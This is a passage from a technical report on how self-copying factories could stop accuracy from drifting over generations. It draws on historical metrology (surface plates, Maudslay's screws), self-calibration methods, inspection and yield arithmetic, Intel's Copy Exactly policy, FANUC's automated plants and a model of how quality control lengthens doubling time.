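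A twist can go undetected in all three comparisons. Ash, in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, imagines three plates that each have two opposite corners high and the other two low. Turning one plate over onto another swaps its left and right sides, so every high corner meets a low one and all three plates fit each other. If the fitter then gives one plate a quarter turn, high corners meet high corners and the twist shows.

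Ash looked for a more complicated shape that would survive the quarter turn, and gave a rough proof that none exists. However, one does exist, according to a calculation made for this report. It has four high and four low areas alternating around the plate's centre, with heights proportional to xy(x² − y²), so a quarter turn leaves the pattern unchanged. An eighth of a turn reveals it, so comparing the plates at several angles is safer.

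Henry Maudslay used the method before his former employee Whitworth, who usually gets the credit for it. Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* (1916) quotes James Nasmyth, another of Maudslay's workmen, who remembered surface plates made three at a time and kept on the benches for checking work. They were so flat that one would float above another on a thin layer of air. Nasmyth believed the method was already very old.

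*The testing of plane surfaces*, a 1912 Royal Society paper, notes that once three plates match, any one of them can serve as the standard for making more. Self-copying machines in any generation could also make new flat plates from three rough ones, so they would never have to rely on their parents' plates for flatness.

### Better screws from worse ones

Maudslay made his first leadscrews without copying older ones. He pressed a curved knife, set at a careful angle, into a turning cylinder of wood or soft metal. The slanting edge drove the cylinder along as it turned, while another tool cut the thread. He made hundreds of screws this way and used the best in his first screw-cutting lathe, a few years before 1800.

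Maudslay then used these screws to make better ones. Holtzapffel reports in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws* that Maudslay turned the leadscrew end for end, or used different parts of it, so that its errors did not always fall in the same place. He also linked two leadscrews so that the cutting tool followed the average of their movements. If their errors are independent and similar in size, the average has about 71 per cent of the error of either screw (this report's calculation).

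A long nut also averages out errors in a screw's thread. One of Maudslay's screws had 50 threads to the inch and a nut 12 inches long, so the nut rested on 600 threads at once. An error in any one thread had little effect on the nut's movement, though a gradual change in pitch along the screw would still have affected it.

Averaging cannot remove an error that is the same everywhere. Maudslay made a brass screw about seven feet long, and its length was off by less than a sixteenth of an inch. He could have corrected the error by changing the gears between the leadscrew and the work, but correcting an error of one part in 1,000 would have required one gear with 1,000 teeth and another with 999.

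Instead, he mounted the tool on a lever whose long arm was ten times the length of its short one. The end of the long arm followed a straight bar beside the lathe. If the bar was out of parallel by one inch over its length, the lever gradually shifted the tool by a tenth of an inch. Correcting an error of a full sixteenth of an inch would have required setting the bar five eighths of an inch out of parallel. The lever also reduced any mistake in setting the bar to a tenth of its size. With this correction, a lathe could cut a screw more accurate in length than its own leadscrew.

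Holtzapffel also tells how Maudslay and his friend Barton each made a 15-inch screw by a different method. The two screws agreed along their whole length, and both men considered them perfect. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined the screws with a pair of microscopes, comparing groups of 20, 50 or 100 threads from different parts of each screw. He found that the pitch varied along the screws and that some threads were irregular in angle. Maudslay and Barton eventually made better screws.

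By the late nineteenth century, toolmakers could grind out most of these irregularities. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Screw* describes a process that starts with a lathe-cut screw and a split nut about 11 inches long. The machinist tightens the nut around the screw and runs it back and forth with oil and emery, an abrasive powder. A long nut that fits tightly on one part of the thread will bind where the thread differs, so the emery wears away the differences. The grinding takes two weeks. The machinist turns the nut end for end every ten minutes, and water around the screw keeps its temperature constant to within 1°C.

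According to the article, a lathe can easily produce a foot-long screw with errors of no more than a thousandth of an inch (25 micrometres). A well-built machine with a ground screw should be able to mark a six-inch scale with no error above a hundred-thousandth of an inch (0.25 micrometres). This accuracy also depends on how the screw is mounted. Since no bearing holds a screw perfectly straight, the article recommends connecting the nut loosely to the carriage, so that a slight wobble hardly affects the carriage's forward movement.

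Grinding makes the pitch uniform without making it correct. If every thread on a screw is one part in 1,000 too coarse, the screw still runs through its nut as smoothly as a perfect one, and only measuring its length reveals the error.

### Separating the instrument's error from the part's

Measuring instruments have errors, which is a problem when the same workshop made both the instrument and the part. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys ways to measure a part accurately without a reference object of known accuracy. Many of these methods take a reading, turn the part or the instrument around, and take another reading.

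A spirit level is the simplest example. If its glass tube sits slightly crooked, it gives a wrong reading on a level table, but turning it end for end reverses the error. Let P be the error in the part and M the error in the instrument. The first reading is R₁ = P + M, and the second, after the reversal, is R₂ = P − M. Therefore

P = (R₁ + R₂)/2 and M = (R₁ − R₂)/2

If the readings are 5 and 1 micrometres, the part has an error of 3 micrometres and the instrument has an error of 2. The same algebra works for a straightedge or a square.

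It works for roundness too. One kind of roundness tester turns the part on a spindle while a stylus touches its edge, so the trace includes any wobble in the spindle. *The Calibration of a Roundness Standard* (Reeve, 1979) describes Donaldson's method, in which the operator turns both the part and the stylus by 180 degrees between two traces. This reverses the sign of the wobble's effect but not of the part's own error, so averaging the traces gives the part's true profile.

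Reeve's own method is to trace the part several times, rotating it a little before each trace. This separates the part's errors, which rotate with it, from the spindle's, which stay in place. Using 12 traces of a glass hemisphere, he measured its profile with an uncertainty of about 10 nanometres, a thousandth of the 10-micrometre tolerance in the drift calculations. More recently, *Comparison of three spindle error motion separation techniques* (Marsh, Couey and Vallance) used Donaldson's method and two others to distinguish errors smaller than a nanometre.

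Angles allow another kind of check because a full circle is always 360 degrees. Estler (1998), in *Uncertainty Analysis for Angle Calibrations Using Circle Closure*, considers a turntable that stops at n supposedly equal steps. The operator compares each step with the same reference angle, whose exact size nobody knows. Since the steps add up to a full circle, their errors must add up to zero. If the measured differences are m₁ to mₙ, the error in the reference angle is therefore

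x = −(m₁ + … + mₙ)/n

Adding x to each difference gives the error in that step. In the following example, made up for this report, a turntable stops at four quarter turns and the reference is a square. The errors are in arcseconds (3,600ths of a degree).

| Quarter turn | Difference from the square | Actual error of the turn |
|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | +1 |
| Second | −1 | −3 |
| Third | +4 | +2 |
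| Fourth | +2 | 0 |
| Total | +8 | 0 |

The square must be 2 arcseconds too small, since comparing it with four turns produced a total difference of 8.

The method still depends on the instrument that measures the differences. If the instrument reads 10 per cent too high, all the results will be 10 per cent too high. But the differences are tiny, so an error of 3 arcseconds is measured as 3.3. Estler also shows how to calibrate two inaccurate turntables against each other by comparing every step of one with every step of the other.

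### Length from light

Any workshop can make a full circle, but it cannot work out the length of a metre from the geometry of its parts. Metrologists now define the metre as the distance light travels through a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. In practice, they often measure length with a laser of known wavelength.

A laser interferometer splits a beam in two and reflects one half off a mirror on the moving carriage. When the two halves meet again, the combined light brightens and dims once for every half wavelength the carriage moves. Half a wavelength of the red light from a helium-neon laser is about 316 nanometres, so a leadscrew that advances the carriage by 4 millimetres produces about 12,600 cycles. The wavelength in air changes slightly with temperature and pressure, so the operator has to measure both and correct for them.

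Most workshops check their work with gauges traceable to the metre through a chain of calibrations. For example, a national laboratory might measure a steel block with light, a company compare its own master block with that one, and the workshop compare its gauge with the master. Phillips, Estler and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* that each calibration has a greater uncertainty than the one before. One reason is that a certificate from the US standards institute for such a block is valid only at exactly 20°C. No laboratory can hold that temperature perfectly, so the block's users have to allow for extra error.

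If the errors in each step are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the steps' uncertainties. The table shows this calculation for an example chain, with values chosen for this report.

| Step | Uncertainty added (micrometres) | Total uncertainty (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Laser measurement | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| National laboratory's block | 0.03 | 0.04 |
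| Company's master block | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Workshop gauge | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| Finished leadscrew | 1.0 | 1.05 |

The last step accounts for most of the total, so a better laser would do almost nothing for the leadscrew.

A workshop far from a national laboratory could use a shorter calibration chain. Evans and Davies (2013) argue in *Certification, self-calibration and uncertainty in optical surface testing* that a measurement can still be traceable if the workshop uses recognised wavelengths of light, calibrates the geometry of its own instruments and carefully works out the uncertainty. This would suit self-copying machines in space, which could not easily send their gauges back to Earth.

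### Correcting a machine by computer

Accurate measurement lets engineers correct a machine without rebuilding it. In the 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did this with a machine that measures the shape of objects by moving a probe around them. NIST's *Three Dimensional Metrology* explains that a slide can have six kinds of error: it can travel the wrong distance, stray vertically, stray sideways, or rotate slightly about any of three axes. A machine with three slides therefore has 18 errors, plus any in the angles between the slides.

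A computer can correct only the errors that repeat every time the machine returns to the same place. The bureau therefore chose a machine that was already very good, with horizontal movements that repeated to within about 25 nanometres. An inaccurate machine would have had more room for improvement, but most such machines also had large random errors.

The machine's leadscrews were among the most accurate in the world, but their errors were larger than the random variation in its movements. The bureau therefore kept the screws to move the machine and added laser interferometers to measure how far it had moved. The team then used more lasers, straightedges and electronic levels to measure the remaining errors at points 5 centimetres apart throughout the machine's working space. A computer stored the results and used them to correct later measurements.

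Error maps made accurate machines cheaper. Previously, an accurate machine had to move along nearly perfect paths and repeat its movements closely. With an error map, it only has to repeat its movements closely. NIST says that nearly all measuring machines of this type now use error maps. In a self-copying factory, a new machine could inherit a bowed slide from its parent and still work accurately, as long as the bow doesn't change.

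Machine-tool builders disagree about how much a computer can correct. Robb Hudson, chief executive of the toolmaker Mitsui Seiki (USA), says in Cutting Tool Engineering's *Added dimensions boost accuracy* that tilting in a slide is impossible to compensate for, which is why his company scrapes its machines by hand. The bureau's map did include tilts, because a computer can work out how far a tilt moves the tip of the probe. But a machine with only three straight slides cannot straighten a tilted cutting tool, even when it can put the tip in the right place. Hudson's argument is therefore stronger for cutting deep or steep surfaces than for measuring the positions of points.

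Some machines can map many of their own errors. Zimmermann and Ibaraki had a five-axis machine tool calibrate itself with a touch probe, and the results agreed with those from a separate test.

### What happens to drift

If the factory measures every new leadscrew against a reference and corrects it, the only error left is what the measurement and correction missed. The parent's error drops out, so *a* in the feedback equation falls to about zero.

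The next table uses the earlier example, where each round of copying adds a constant bias of 1 micrometre and a random error with a standard deviation of 1 micrometre. It assumes that correction removes the bias and leaves a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 micrometres. Each figure is the bias plus three standard deviations, calculated for this report.

| Generation | Error without correction (micrometres) | Error when each leadscrew is corrected (micrometres) |
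|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 25 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 130 | 1.5 |

Without correction, the line's error reaches the 10-micrometre tolerance in the fourth generation. Correction keeps the hundredth leadscrew as accurate as the first, and a parent machine that is 9 micrometres out can make a new one that is only 1 micrometre out.

The reference must not drift either. If each factory copies its gauge from its parent's gauge, errors accumulate over the generations, as they do with copied leadscrews. But gauges are simple objects, and a careful copy might add a bias of only 0.05 micrometres and a random error of the same size. By this report's calculation, the gauges would be out by about 1.3 micrometres after the 14 generations needed to grow from a million machines to 10 billion, and by 10 micrometres after about 160 generations. Copied gauges would therefore be accurate enough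 for an industrial expansion on Earth, but not for copying that continues indefinitely.

A laser avoids even this slow drift, because its wavelength depends on the atoms that produce the light, not on the dimensions of an older laser. A single master gauge shared by every factory would also avoid it. If the master were wrong, every machine would have the same error, but their parts would still fit together.

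### What correction requires

Temperature is the most common difficulty. A steel leadscrew one metre long grows by about 12 micrometres for each degree Celsius, enough to use up the whole tolerance in the drift example. Mitsui Seiki builds its machines in rooms kept within 0.4°C of 20°C, which still lets the leadscrew's length change by almost 5 micrometres in either direction. If the gauge is also steel and equally warm, it expands by nearly the same amount and most of the error cancels. A laser's wavelength does not expand with the steel, so anyone measuring with a laser has to know the leadscrew's temperature.

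The machines also have to be repeatable, because an error map cannot correct the unpredictable errors caused by a loose bearing. They therefore still need good bearings and stiff frames, even when a computer corrects their errors.

A person or a machine also has to do the fitting. Hudson says that scraping a machine can take a week. A technician scrapes the surfaces that hold the slides, checks them with an optical instrument called an autocollimator, and scrapes again wherever they are out of tolerance. If the assembled machine fails a later check, technicians take it apart and redo the work. A self-copying factory would have to automate this work or rely more on error maps. A robot could repeat the simple cycle of finding a high spot and removing a little metal, but it would have to control its cuts to within a few micrometres.

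A fully self-copying factory would also have to copy its measuring equipment. Flat plates are easy to make, since the three-plate method needs only iron, colouring and a scraper. Lasers, electronic levels and computers are much harder, and Chirikjian's proposal for machines in space has lasers and computers sent from Earth. The factory would need fewer lasers than lathes, because one set of instruments can map many machines, even with repeat measurements as the machines wear. If the supply of lasers stopped, the factory could use copied gauges instead, but their accuracy would slowly drift.

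## Inspection, scrap and recalibration in working factories

Measuring every new machine against a reference stops drift, but it takes time, and any machine that fails must be repaired or scrapped. Ordinary factories already do this work, so they are the best guide to how much time, repair and scrap quality control would involve in a self-copying factory. However, many of the figures come from the companies themselves.

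### How small failure rates add up

Yield is the share of output that passes inspection and can be used. If a product takes N steps, and each one succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, the yield is

Y = p^N

If a product takes 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of the products are good. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.99 per cent raises that share to about 90 per cent. The same formula gives the share of perfect copies of a sequence, with units in place of steps.

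Chip factories need very reliable steps because each wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made, goes through hundreds of them. Intel (1998), in an issue of its technology journal, puts the number at 300 to 500 and reports that 90 per cent of wafers reached the end of the line in 1997. Over 400 steps, that means losing about one wafer in 3,800 at each step on average (this report's calculation). Some of the chips on a finished wafer don't work, and a few more fail in assembly and testing. The last column of the table multiplies Intel's yields for these three stages.

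| Year | Wafers that reach the end | Working chips on a finished wafer | Chips that pass assembly and testing | Overall yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 40% | 40% | 90% | 14% |
| 1997 | 90% | 85% | 99% | 76% |
| 2003 (projected in 1998) | 95% | 95% | 99% | 89% |

In 1975 a factory had to start about seven chips for every one it could sell. By 1997 it had to start only 1.3, so perfect yields could have raised output by at most a third.

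In a machine shop, a step succeeds if the dimension it produces is within tolerance. Engineers compare the tolerance with the normal spread of the results, and call the ratio process capability. If the tolerance is T in either direction and the results have a standard deviation of s, the capability is

C = T / 3s

A capability of 1 means that the tolerance equals three standard deviations. The next table, calculated for this report, uses a tolerance of 10 micrometres and assumes the results are normally distributed around the right value.

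| Standard deviation (micrometres) | Capability | Parts out of tolerance | Machines with all of 1,000 such dimensions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.67 | 4.6% | almost none |
| 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.27% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 1.33 | 63 per million | 94% |
| 2.0 | 1.67 | 0.6 per million | 99.9% |

A process that is good enough for one part may therefore be useless for a machine with 1,000 critical dimensions.

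When the average result is off target by b, engineers replace T in the formula with T − b. If the process in the third row drifts by 2.5 micrometres, its capability falls from 1.33 to 1. The share of bad parts rises from 63 to about 1,350 per million, and only 26 per cent of machines have every dimension within tolerance. The spread stays the same, so a factory that monitored only the spread would miss the drift.

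### Good parts rejected and bad parts passed

An inspector can make two mistakes, rejecting a good part or passing a bad one. Suppose 1 per cent of parts are bad, and the inspection rejects 1 per cent of the good parts and passes 5 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 parts, five bad ones get through. The scrap bin then holds 95 bad parts and 99 good ones. If better machining reduces the share of bad parts to 0.1 per cent, the bin holds about 10 bad parts and 100 good ones. (These numbers, and the others in this discussion of inspection mistakes, are calculations for this report.)

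As machining improves, most of the scrap is good parts that inspection wrongly rejects. Cells have the same problem, because the enzyme that loads isoleucine onto tRNA uses nearly all of its extra fuel to discard isoleucine, the correct amino acid.

False rejections also compound. If each of 100 checks wrongly rejects 1 per cent of flawless machines, only 37 per cent of flawless machines pass them all. Measuring each rejected part a second time would cut false rejections from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, provided the two measurements err independently. But rejected bad parts would also be measured again, and the share of bad parts that pass would rise from 5 to almost 10 per cent.

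Moving the limit has a similar drawback. Suppose a gauge has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 micrometre. A part that is 11 micrometres out, just beyond a 10-micrometre tolerance, passes 16 per cent of the time. If the factory accepts only readings below 8 micrometres, the same part passes about once in 700 tries. But the factory also rejects 84 per cent of the parts that are 9 micrometres out, which are within tolerance.

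Chip inspection can both flag harmless differences and miss real faults. Intel describes optical tools that compare each chip with its neighbours and count any difference as a defect. When engineers make these tools more sensitive, the tools start to flag harmless variations in colour and in the grain of the metal. The comparison also cannot detect a fault that every chip shares, just as checking that bricks fit together cannot reveal that their mould has drifted.

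Factories also use measurements to decide when a process, and not just a part, has gone wrong. Intel's technicians plot defect counts on a chart with limits based on normal variation, and respond when a count falls outside the limits. If the limits are three standard deviations from the average, about one reading in 370 will fall outside them by chance. A factory taking 100 readings a day would have a false alarm roughly every four days.

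### Where to put the checks

A final test finds bad products only after the factory has done all the work on them. The table compares ways of checking a product that takes 1,000 steps, each with a success rate of 99.9 per cent. Its figures were calculated for this report and assume that the checks are instant and error-free.

| When the factory checks | What it does with a fault | Steps of work per good product |
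|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | scraps the product | 2,720 |
| Every 100 steps | scraps the product | 1,810 |
| Every 100 steps | redoes the last 100 steps | 1,105 |
| After every step | scraps the product | 1,720 |
| After every step | redoes the step | 1,001 |

If a factory scraps everything that fails inspection, ten checks save almost as much work as 1,000. Being able to undo a fault saves more work than checking more often. A machinist can cut more from a part that is too large, but cannot put metal back on one that is too small.

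Early checks are even more valuable when a fault persists. A badly adjusted machine spoils every product that passes through it until someone notices. Intel gives the example of a line that takes six weeks from start to finish. If the factory tests only at the end, up to six weeks of production can be faulty before anyone knows. Five inspection points on the line reduce this to one week. If faults are equally likely to start anywhere on the line, the average loss falls from three weeks of production to half a week (this report's calculation).

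The five inspection points take half a day each, adding two and a half days to the six weeks, and they need equipment and staff. Intel concludes that the cost per chip is lowest at an intermediate number of inspection points, because adding points stops faults sooner but eventually costs more than it saves.

The output lost to a scrapped part depends on where in the line it fails. Every factory has a bottleneck, the step with the lowest capacity, which limits the output of the whole line. Karl Kempf, writing in the same issue of Intel's journal, describes a three-step line whose second step can handle only 700 units per shift. If the first step spoils a few units, the factory can start a few more, because that step has spare capacity. If the third step spoils 5 per cent, output falls from 700 to 665, because the bottleneck has no spare capacity to replace the spoiled units. A check just before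 the bottleneck is therefore especially useful, because it keeps defective units from using up the bottleneck's capacity.

In another of the journal's examples, a factory kept processing wafers while it waited for test results. A simulation showed that this put the wafers at risk without increasing output, so the factory could wait for the results without producing less.

### Following an error from station to station

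Inspection can show that a product is defective without showing which step caused the defect. Finding that step is difficult in car factories, where at least 25 to 35 stations position the 150 to 250 sheet-metal parts of a body, and dozens more add welds. *Time-Based Competition in Multistage Manufacturing* (Ceglarek, Huang and colleagues, 2004) reviews stream-of-variation analysis, which traces errors back through the stations.

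At each station, pins go through holes in the parts to hold them in place for welding. Suppose a worn pin at the first station leaves one end of a panel 1 millimetre too low when the station welds it to a second, correctly placed panel. The next station puts one pin through a hole in the good panel and another, 2 metres away, through a hole in the low end of the bad one. Bringing the two holes level turns the whole assembly by half a millimetre per metre. The good panel is now tilted too, and anything welded on at this station will be out of line with it. (The example was made up for this report.)

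The method describes this with an equation for each station, k:

x(k) = A × x(k−1) + B × u(k) + w(k)

Here x lists the dimensional errors in the assembly, and u lists the errors in the station's pins. A and B are matrices, or tables of numbers, calculated from the design. A gives the effect of moving the assembly from one set of pins to the next, and B gives the effect of a misplaced pin. The last term, w, covers whatever the model leaves out. The equation has the same form as the feedback equation for protein errors, but it follows many errors at once, from station to station instead of generation to generation.

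A second equation gives the measurements, y, that sensors would record:

y(k) = C × x(k) + v(k)

C depends on where the sensors are, and v is their random error. An engineer can use both equations to calculate in advance the pattern of measurements each faulty pin would produce at the end of the line, then look for those patterns in the real measurements.

Ceglarek and colleagues tested this on a simulated line with three assembly stations, four parts and eight sensors at the end. They made one pin at the first station faulty and simulated 500 assemblies. They compared patterns by treating each as a direction and measuring the angle between them, where 0 degrees means identical patterns and 90 degrees means unrelated ones. The main pattern in the measurements was 2.8 degrees from the one predicted for the faulty pin and 18 degrees from the next closest predicted pattern.

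The method could not have identified every fault. At each station, a sideways error in the main pin of one part produces the same pattern as a sideways error in the main pin of the other. Sensors at the end of the line can detect only that the gap between the two parts is wrong. Measuring the parts before they leave the station should show which one moved. The model also leaves out errors in the shape of the sheet-metal parts. This omission is reasonable for panels that overlap and can slide before welding, but less so for machined parts that butt against each other.

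A factory that measures every car body has to accept less accurate measurements. According to the review, a coordinate measuring machine is accurate to 0.01 millimetres, but workers have to take the body off the line, and the machine can measure only about eight bodies in an eight-hour shift. Laser sensors on the line measure 100 to 150 points on every body in a few seconds, but only to about 0.25 millimetres. A factory can use the lasers to notice a change quickly and the slower machine to measure it more accurately.

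Dimensional errors are expensive to fix when they are discovered late. Ceglarek and colleagues report that 67 to 70 per cent of design changes in the car and aerospace industries result from dimensional variation. They put the cost of repair and rework caused by changes after the design stage at $84 per vehicle, excluding overheads and the cost of changing the process. That would be about 0.4 per cent of the price of a hypothetical $20,000 car. Delay probably matters more than this cost. One American car plant took 14 months to approach its planned output after starting a new assembly line, and most of the problems involved dimensions.

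### Drift in use and how often to check for it

Machines lose accuracy through heat, wear and accidents. Ben Schawe of the toolmaker Mazak, which air-conditions all its factories, told Cutting Tool Engineering that nobody can make accurate parts in a workshop that is at 50°F one day and 90°F the next. By this report's arithmetic, a one-metre steel leadscrew would grow by about 270 micrometres over that range, which is 27 times the tolerance used in the drift calculations.

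Wear is slower. Robb Hudson of Mitsui Seiki told the magazine that the forces and vibrations of cutting hard metals wear out the screws that move the machine and eventually the spindle. He expects a machine good enough to make parts for other machine tools to keep its accuracy for 75,000 hours, or about 15 years at 5,000 hours a year. This is a manufacturer's standard for its own best machines, and ordinary ones probably fall short of it. One customer, Coldwater Machine, considers its 30-year-old Mitsui Seiki as good as new, but its manufacturing manager says the company was lucky to find the machine.

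Tooling wears, as machines do. Ceglarek and colleagues list worn locating pins, dirt and pits on the surfaces that parts rest on, and clamps that gradually lose pressure. Any of these can move a part out of position even when the machine that cuts or welds it is still accurate.

If wear is steady, choosing when to recalibrate is simple. If a newly corrected machine is accurate to within 1.5 micrometres and wear adds 1 micrometre of error per 1,000 hours, the error reaches a 10-micrometre limit after 8,500 hours, or about a year of continuous work. In practice the owner would recalibrate sooner, because the rate of wear varies and parts made late in the year would have little tolerance left.

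Collisions are harder to plan for because they come without warning. If a tool hits a clamp and knocks the machine out of line, everything it makes before the next check may be scrap. Suppose each check takes c hours, the machine works for t hours between checks, and a collision happens every m hours on average. The share of working time lost is then roughly

c/t + t/2m

The first term is the time spent checking. The second is the time spent making scrap, since an average collision happens halfway between two checks. The total is smallest when

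t = √(2cm)

The next table applies this formula, derived for this report, to three check lengths. The collision rates are illustrative, and the calculation omits repair time.

| Length of check | Best interval, one collision per 2,000 hours | Time lost | Best interval, one collision per 20,000 hours | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 179 hours | 8.9% | 566 hours | 2.8% |
| 1 hour | 63 hours | 3.2% | 200 hours | 1.0% |
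| 5 minutes | 18 hours | 0.9% | 58 hours | 0.3% |

Quick checks save time because they occupy the machine for less of the day and happen more often, so they catch faults sooner. The best arrangement is probably a short daily test with a probe, and a full calibration only when the test finds a change.

Downtime for calibration reduces a factory's output only if the machine is a bottleneck or other machines run out of work while they wait for it. Kempf recommends that technicians maintain the bottleneck first, and reports that doing so can raise output by as much as 5 per cent with the same equipment and budget.

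Parts made on a more accurate machine also need less checking. Before Coldwater bought its Mitsui Seiki, workers making parts with a tolerance of about 5 micrometres cut each part roughly, carried it to a measuring machine, brought it back, cut a little more and measured it again. The company says the new machine reduced processing time by at least 50 to 60 per cent, because it can finish a part without stopping for measurements. Some of that saving may have come from faster cutting, but measuring and re-cutting must have taken a large share of the original time.

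Factories can concentrate quality control on a few machines that make parts for other machines, such as master lathes that cut the leadscrews for a growing stock of lathes. DMG Mori told Cutting Tool Engineering that six of its milling machines produce many of the major components for two of its product lines in California.

### Intel's identical factories

Intel has tried to copy whole factories. Until the early 1990s, its engineers treated each new factory as a chance to improve the process. They bought the latest equipment and adjusted the recipes, and yields dropped so predictably that employees called the dip the Intel U. With one generation of chips, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and its yields took about a year to match the original factory's.

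The company responded with a policy called Copy Exactly, which required every factory to have the same equipment, recipe, air conditioning and even paint. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk published by a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, an Intel executive recalls that when the 21 people at a meeting asked whether they could vote on the idea, he agreed but claimed 22 votes for himself, enough to overrule them all.

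In a detailed account in Intel's journal, Chris McDonald, one of the company's engineers, describes the rule of copying anything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Small details had caused trouble before. The length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect, and as chip features shrank, air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water had also begun to matter.

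Engineers compared each new factory with the original at four levels. They first matched each machine's inputs, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures. They then matched the result of each step, such as film thickness, then the behaviour of small test structures, and finally the finished chips. If a result didn't match, they had to find the cause. They were not allowed to compensate by adjusting another setting, because that might correct the measured value but change one that nobody was measuring.

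The same policy applied after the factory opened. An engineer who found an improvement had to get every site to adopt it, normally within a week. Teams from the development line and the new factories audited each other, and all the sites used the same documents instead of making their own copies.

The policy also made faults easier to find. When one of the new lines had a subtle problem with its metal wiring, the engineers only had to check the few known differences between the factories and look for copying mistakes. They had two possible causes, and within a week a simple experiment showed that the problem came from a typing error in a recipe. McDonald estimates that the older approach would have taken many weeks.

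He reports that two new factories matched the yield of the development line from the start, and that this later became routine. The account is Intel's own, and its graphs compare different generations of chips, so other improvements may have contributed. But the policy plausibly caused much of the change, because yield had dropped each time Intel moved a process to a new factory, and then these drops stopped.

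Strict matching has drawbacks. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) quotes an equipment maker's marketing director as saying that Intel used some of the oldest and most outdated equipment in the business. He had an interest in selling newer machines, but the policy does require each factory to buy whatever the development line used. The executive in the Stanford talk says the policy also drives many engineers nuts, because they want to adjust their own factory to get the best results.

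Terwiesch and Xu, whose work the Intel Foundation partly funded, built a mathematical model to find out when these costs are worth paying. In the model, a factory's knowledge of its process grows with the effort it puts into learning and shrinks with every change to the recipe. The best choice can therefore be to delay an improvement, even a free one. In an example calculated for this report, a change makes each wafer 5 per cent cheaper but temporarily lowers the yield from 80 to 70 per cent. Each good chip then costs about 9 per cent more until the yield recovers.

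They find that freezing the process is worthwhile when the factory's staff understand it poorly at first, learning is difficult, demand grows steeply and the product will soon be obsolete. Most of Intel's competitors knew about the policy and chose not to follow it. McDonald adds that the policy would stifle the development of new processes, and that established factories should stay matched but need not always be identical.

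Copying a process precisely also copies its weaknesses, including poor yield. McDonald mentions that the new factories had the same known areas for improvement as the development line. In 2025, TrendForce relayed press reports that Intel did not expect world-class yields from its 18A process until early 2027, and that part of its new Arizona factory's capacity would stand unused until then. Most of the early wafers for one 18A processor came from Oregon, where Intel develops its processes. Tom's Hardware's *The Panther stalks* guesses that the company wanted to raise the yield there before moving production to Arizona.

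For self-copying machines, Intel's policy of copying its factories is better evidence about matching a copy to its original than about copying over many generations. Intel copied each new factory from a development line, so each was only one generation from the original. It also bought the factories' equipment from outside suppliers, so no factory inherited dimensional errors from another factory's machine tools.

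### Robots that help to make robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, is closer to a self-copying factory. Robots help to build its robots, and it was making about 8,000 a month when it completed its 750,000th, according to the International Federation of Robotics item *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*.

FANUC says it has automated the whole process of making the metal parts for its motors. Its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes lathes and grinding machines that robots load from an automatic warehouse. The automated work also includes cleaning, inspection, shipping and some of the setup, such as changing the jaws that hold parts in a lathe. FANUC moved this work into a single new building in June 2024.

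According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, robots have cut, bent, welded and painted cabinets for robot controllers at the company's sheet-metal factory since 2000, but the first building had frequent short stoppages. Stoppages compound as faults do. If 20 machines in a row each work 99 per cent of the time and none can run without the others, the line works only 82 per cent of the time (this report's calculation). In the second building, which opened in 2011, FANUC gave the robots cameras and put stores of parts between machines so that one could stop without idling the next.

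The third building, from 2016, added more inspection. Machines there check the angle of each bend, monitor stud welding, check stud positions, and confirm the welds on cable clamps. FANUC says this made quality more stable. Since 2022 it has been renewing the first building so that it can run for long hours with few staff. It has replaced some cables with wireless devices because cables kept causing trouble, and has automated die cleaning.

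FANUC reports that the renewed building can produce 40 per cent more than the third, but it doesn't give a yield, a scrap rate or the length of an unattended run in either of its factory descriptions. A cabinet needs far less precision than the gears and bearings in a robot's joints, so success with cabinets is weak evidence that robots could make an entire robot without help.

Claims about unattended work vary. FANUC's European website mentions long hours of continuous unmanned machining. Industrial Automation India, a trade publication, says production lines can run unattended for up to 30 days with almost no defects, but it also says people are essential for preventive maintenance, programming and supervision.

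For a factory with 100 machines to have an even chance of running for 30 days without any machine stopping, each machine would have to average about 104,000 hours, or 12 years, between breakdowns. This calculation, made for this report, assumes that breakdowns are random and independent. If the claim is right, it more likely means that a machine can stop and wait for repair while the others keep working.

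## How quality control lengthens the doubling time

Checking, recalibration and scrap use equipment, time or output that could have gone into new machines. Each loss may be only a few per cent, but it recurs in every doubling. The effect on the doubling time depends on the size of the losses and on whether the original estimate already allowed for them.

### A growth model with four losses

Suppose a group of factories puts all its output into expanding itself, and would grow at a rate g₀ if nothing ever needed checking or went wrong. Quality control changes the rate to

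g = g₀ × (1 − f) × (1 − d) × y − w

Here f is the share of equipment used for checking instead of production, d is the share of working time lost to recalibration, y is the yield, and w is the share of the stock that faults disable each year, beyond ordinary wear. The doubling time is ln(2)/g, or 0.693/g. The model and its results are calculations made for this report.

Factories that would double every 12 months on output alone take about 14.5 months if f is 10 per cent, d is 3 per cent, y is 95 per cent and w is zero. Growing from a million machines to 10 billion then takes 16 years instead of 13.3.

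The third column of the next table applies one loss at a time. The last two columns change one loss and keep the others at their values in the example.

| Loss | Value in the example | Doubling time with this loss alone | Value that gives a 24-month doubling time | Value that stops growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment used for checking (f) | 10% | 13.3 months | 46% | 100% |
| Time lost to recalibration (d) | 3% | 12.4 months | 42% | 100% |
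| Yield (y) | 95% | 12.6 months | 57% | 0% |
| Extra retirement per year (w) | 0% | 12.0 months | 23% | 57% |

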